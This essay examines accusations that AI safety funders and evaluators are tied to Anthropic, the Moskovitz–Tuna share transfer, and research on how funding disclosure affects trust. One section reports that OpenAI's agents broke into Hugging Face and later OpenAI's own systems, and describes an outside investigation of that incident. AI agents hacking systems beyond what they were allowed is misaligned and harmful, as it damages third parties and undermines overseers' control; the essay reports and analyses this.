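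The Bull Moose Project, a political group, claims that organisations "backed by Anthropic" have spent $6 billion supporting Democrats and left-wing causes. Its report, *The $43 Billion Machine*, puts Dustin Moskovitz at the centre and attributes $3.9 billion of grants to Coefficient Giving. The New York Post repeated these figures in a story that *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called deceptive. The Post itself reported that candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations together received about $611 million, roughly a tenth of the $6 billion.

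Coefficient Giving's past grants came mainly from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune, not from Anthropic, and many paid for global health and farm animal welfare. Transformer notes that Coefficient Giving was funding AI safety before Anthropic existed. The charge may become more accurate once Anthropic's staff can give away their shares.

Crozier (2026) made a similar accusation in the Washington Examiner article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. The Examiner also reported on the donors behind the Tarbell Center's journalism fellowships in *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. The centre's director, Cillian Crosson, replied in the article that donors have no say over the centre's work and that the centre has no say over what fellows publish. NBC had told its audience that the Future of Life Institute partly funds the centre.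 The institute also funds Holly Elmore's campaign to pause AI, so not all donors to AI safety are allies of Anthropic.

Bass wants Congress to investigate. Bass argues that the rise in Anthropic's shares funds both journalism that frightens people about AI and evaluators who offer the remedy, and that this could slow American AI while China wins. Bass says METR is "on Anthropic's payroll", which isn't literally true because METR refuses the company's money. The claimed connection is that one of METR's supposed funders holds Anthropic shares.

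Elmore thinks Coefficient Giving protects Anthropic from people who want to stop it, whereas Bass thinks the same network of donors spreads too much alarm. Both accusations could be partly right if funders paid for warnings about AI but avoided demands that would shut Anthropic down. A grant to Elmore's campaign would reassure her but look to Bass like more propaganda, so a funder can't win both of them over by changing what it funds. It might do better by publishing more about how it decides.

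Some people within effective altruism share the concern about independence without accusing anyone of bad faith. A forum post, *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, compares AI safety groups that rely on wealth from Anthropic to an institute that tests a drug company's products with the company's money. The drugs may be good and the researchers honest, but the institute becomes less able to say that a drug doesn't work. Safety groups could likewise lose the ability to call for limits on Anthropic, even if the company is behaving well today.

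Most of these complaints are mainly about money, and staff moves play a fairly small part in them. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) is an exception. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, had published a letter urging AI companies to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Bak-Coleman found the same names recurring across the group's members and called this a revolving door. Page Hedley, for example, has advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy and co-founded Guidelight, which Hedley now runs.

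Hedley's career links a company, a safety funder and a newer organisation in the same field, so an outsider may reasonably ask which of them is checking the others. But Sacks and the Bull Moose Project could have made almost the same case if Karnofsky and Carlsmith had never joined Anthropic. Those moves may have damaged trust among people who follow the field closely but made little difference to its political opponents.

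### What happened to the Moskovitz and Tuna shares

In 2025, Moskovitz and Tuna transferred Anthropic shares to a nonprofit, the most visible step to protect Coefficient Giving's independence. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz* dates the transfer to November and values the shares at $500 million. It describes them as only part of the couple's stake, which it roughly estimates at 0.8% to 2.5% of the company.

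The shares may now be worth far more. If the $500 million is based on Anthropic's $60 billion valuation in early 2025, the shares were about 0.8% of the company. The same percentage would have been worth about $11 billion at the November 2026 offer price, or somewhat less after dilution from later share issues. Bass's unconfirmed figure of $7.7 billion for mid-2026 is therefore plausible.

Giving up the personal profit answers the accusation that Moskovitz and Tuna fund AI safety to make themselves richer. It doesn't answer the broader worry, because the nonprofit still gains when Anthropic does well. The public accounts also leave several things unclear:

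- whether the couple kept any Anthropic shares
- which nonprofit received the shares, although Bass says it was the Good Ventures Foundation
- who decides when to sell
- whether the proceeds will pay for AI safety grants

If Bass is right about the recipient, the shares belong to the nonprofit that pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants. Moskovitz and Tuna could then have removed a conflict of interest from their own finances, but the money for grants would still depend partly on Anthropic's value. The nonprofit could reduce the problem by publishing a timetable for selling the shares. Outsiders would see its stake in Anthropic shrink, and nobody could accuse it of using private information to time its sales.

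Coefficient Giving changed its name the same month, partly to distinguish itself from Good Ventures, according to Transformer. Working for other donors should make it less dependent on the couple behind Good Ventures. But if many of the new donors work at Anthropic, the "Anthropic Foundation" label will be harder to lose.

### OpenAI lets Redwood in

The investigation of the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in is a test of whether Coefficient Giving's ties discredit its grantees. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents carried out the attack and that OpenAI asked Redwood Research and METR to analyse it. Coefficient Giving helped Redwood get started and gave it $36 million in November 2025.

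Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) did the investigation and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist, and the other two work for METR. Ajeya Cotra used to lead technical safety grantmaking at Open Philanthropy and has served on Redwood's board. Anyone who thought that connections to the funder made a report unreliable had plenty of reason to object to this one.

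OpenAI didn't pay for the investigation, but it gave the team free use of its models, worth about $400,000. The team spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered and could redact any non-public information. It also commented on drafts, and the team then changed some of the emphasis and tone. The investigation didn't cover the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems or the quality of the company's response.

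Wijk and colleagues also disclosed that METR relies on good relationships with AI companies, and that they knew their report might discourage those companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They wrote that this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. This conflict came from needing OpenAI's cooperation and would have existed whoever had funded Redwood.

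Nobody appears to have publicly rejected the findings because of Redwood's funding. One critic, in the discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong, criticized only OpenAI, for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The critic wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, which examines transport accidents in the United States. Stan drew attention to Redwood's grant, but mainly to warn that scrutiny of AI companies was becoming tied to the companies' valuations.

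OpenAI's choice is encouraging for Coefficient Giving. OpenAI is Anthropic's main rival, and it was still willing to show over a thousand unredacted transcripts to people with links to a funder that some call the "Anthropic Foundation". But OpenAI may have had few qualified investigators to choose from, and its control over the terms limited its risk.

The case is also an easy test, because people who suspect Coefficient Giving of favouring Anthropic have no reason to expect leniency towards OpenAI. A Redwood report clearing Anthropic after a similar incident would be a harder test. The reaction to METR suggests that critics might challenge Redwood's independence too. When Anthropic's chief executive proposed METR as an evaluator in September 2026, Bass and Gyges both challenged its independence within days, before it had published anything in that role.

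### How people react when they learn who paid

Medical researchers have tested how much disclosure affects trust. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) sent summaries of invented drug trials to 503 American doctors, of whom 269 replied. The summaries varied in how rigorous the trial was and in whether they listed a drug company, the government or no funder.

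When a summary named a drug company as the funder, rather than naming no funder, the odds that doctors would rate the trial as more rigorous fell by 37%, the odds of greater confidence in the results by 29%, and the odds of greater willingness to prescribe the drug by 32%. The odds of greater willingness to prescribe were about half those for a government-funded trial. The doctors could tell good trials from bad ones, but they marked down company-funded trials at every level of rigour. If lawmakers treated AI research the same way, even careful reports from a distrusted source would lose credibility.

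Later trials found that disclosure had less effect. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, psychiatrists in the Netherlands assessed a trial of a fictitious drug, and disclosing industry funding made no detectable difference to how reliable or relevant they found it. Psychiatrists who saw drug company representatives or had received industry money found the trial more credible, while those with more scientific experience found it less credible. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* compared three groups of general practitioners and found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect on their confidence. *Characteristics of physicians receiving large payments from pharmaceutical companies* says there is scant evidence that disclosure helps readers judge research.

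Disclosure can also change how the person with the conflict behaves. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had 147 students play a game in which some guessed the value of coins in a jar and others, who had seen the jar up close, advised them. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others if it was high. When advisers who gained from high guesses had to disclose this, their average suggestion rose from about $20 to about $24. The guessers allowed for some of the bias but not enough, so their average guess rose from about $17 to about $18, which left them worse off and the advisers better off.

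An adviser who has admitted a conflict may exaggerate, either because they feel freer to or because the listener is likely to discount the advice. A grantmaker who tells colleagues about a spouse at Anthropic could do the same. However, the students were playing a short game, while grantmakers work with the same colleagues for years and have a reputation to lose. Their colleagues can also ask for a second opinion, which the guessers could not.

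These experiments are only a rough guide to trust in safety funders. The doctors were reacting to money from a company that sold the drug under test. The link between a report by Redwood or METR and a former Coefficient Giving employee who now works at Anthropic is much weaker, so the effect on trust may be smaller. But the effect could be larger in politics, where opponents repeat the connection for months and few people read the report.

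There appears to be no published survey on how far people trust AI research funded by AI companies, or by a foundation whose former staff work at one. Such a survey could show two groups of legislative staff the same METR summary. One group would read that Coefficient Giving had funded the work, and the other would also read that a co-founder of Coefficient Giving now works at Anthropic. The difference between their answers would measure how much the move reduced trust, separately from any distrust of the funder.
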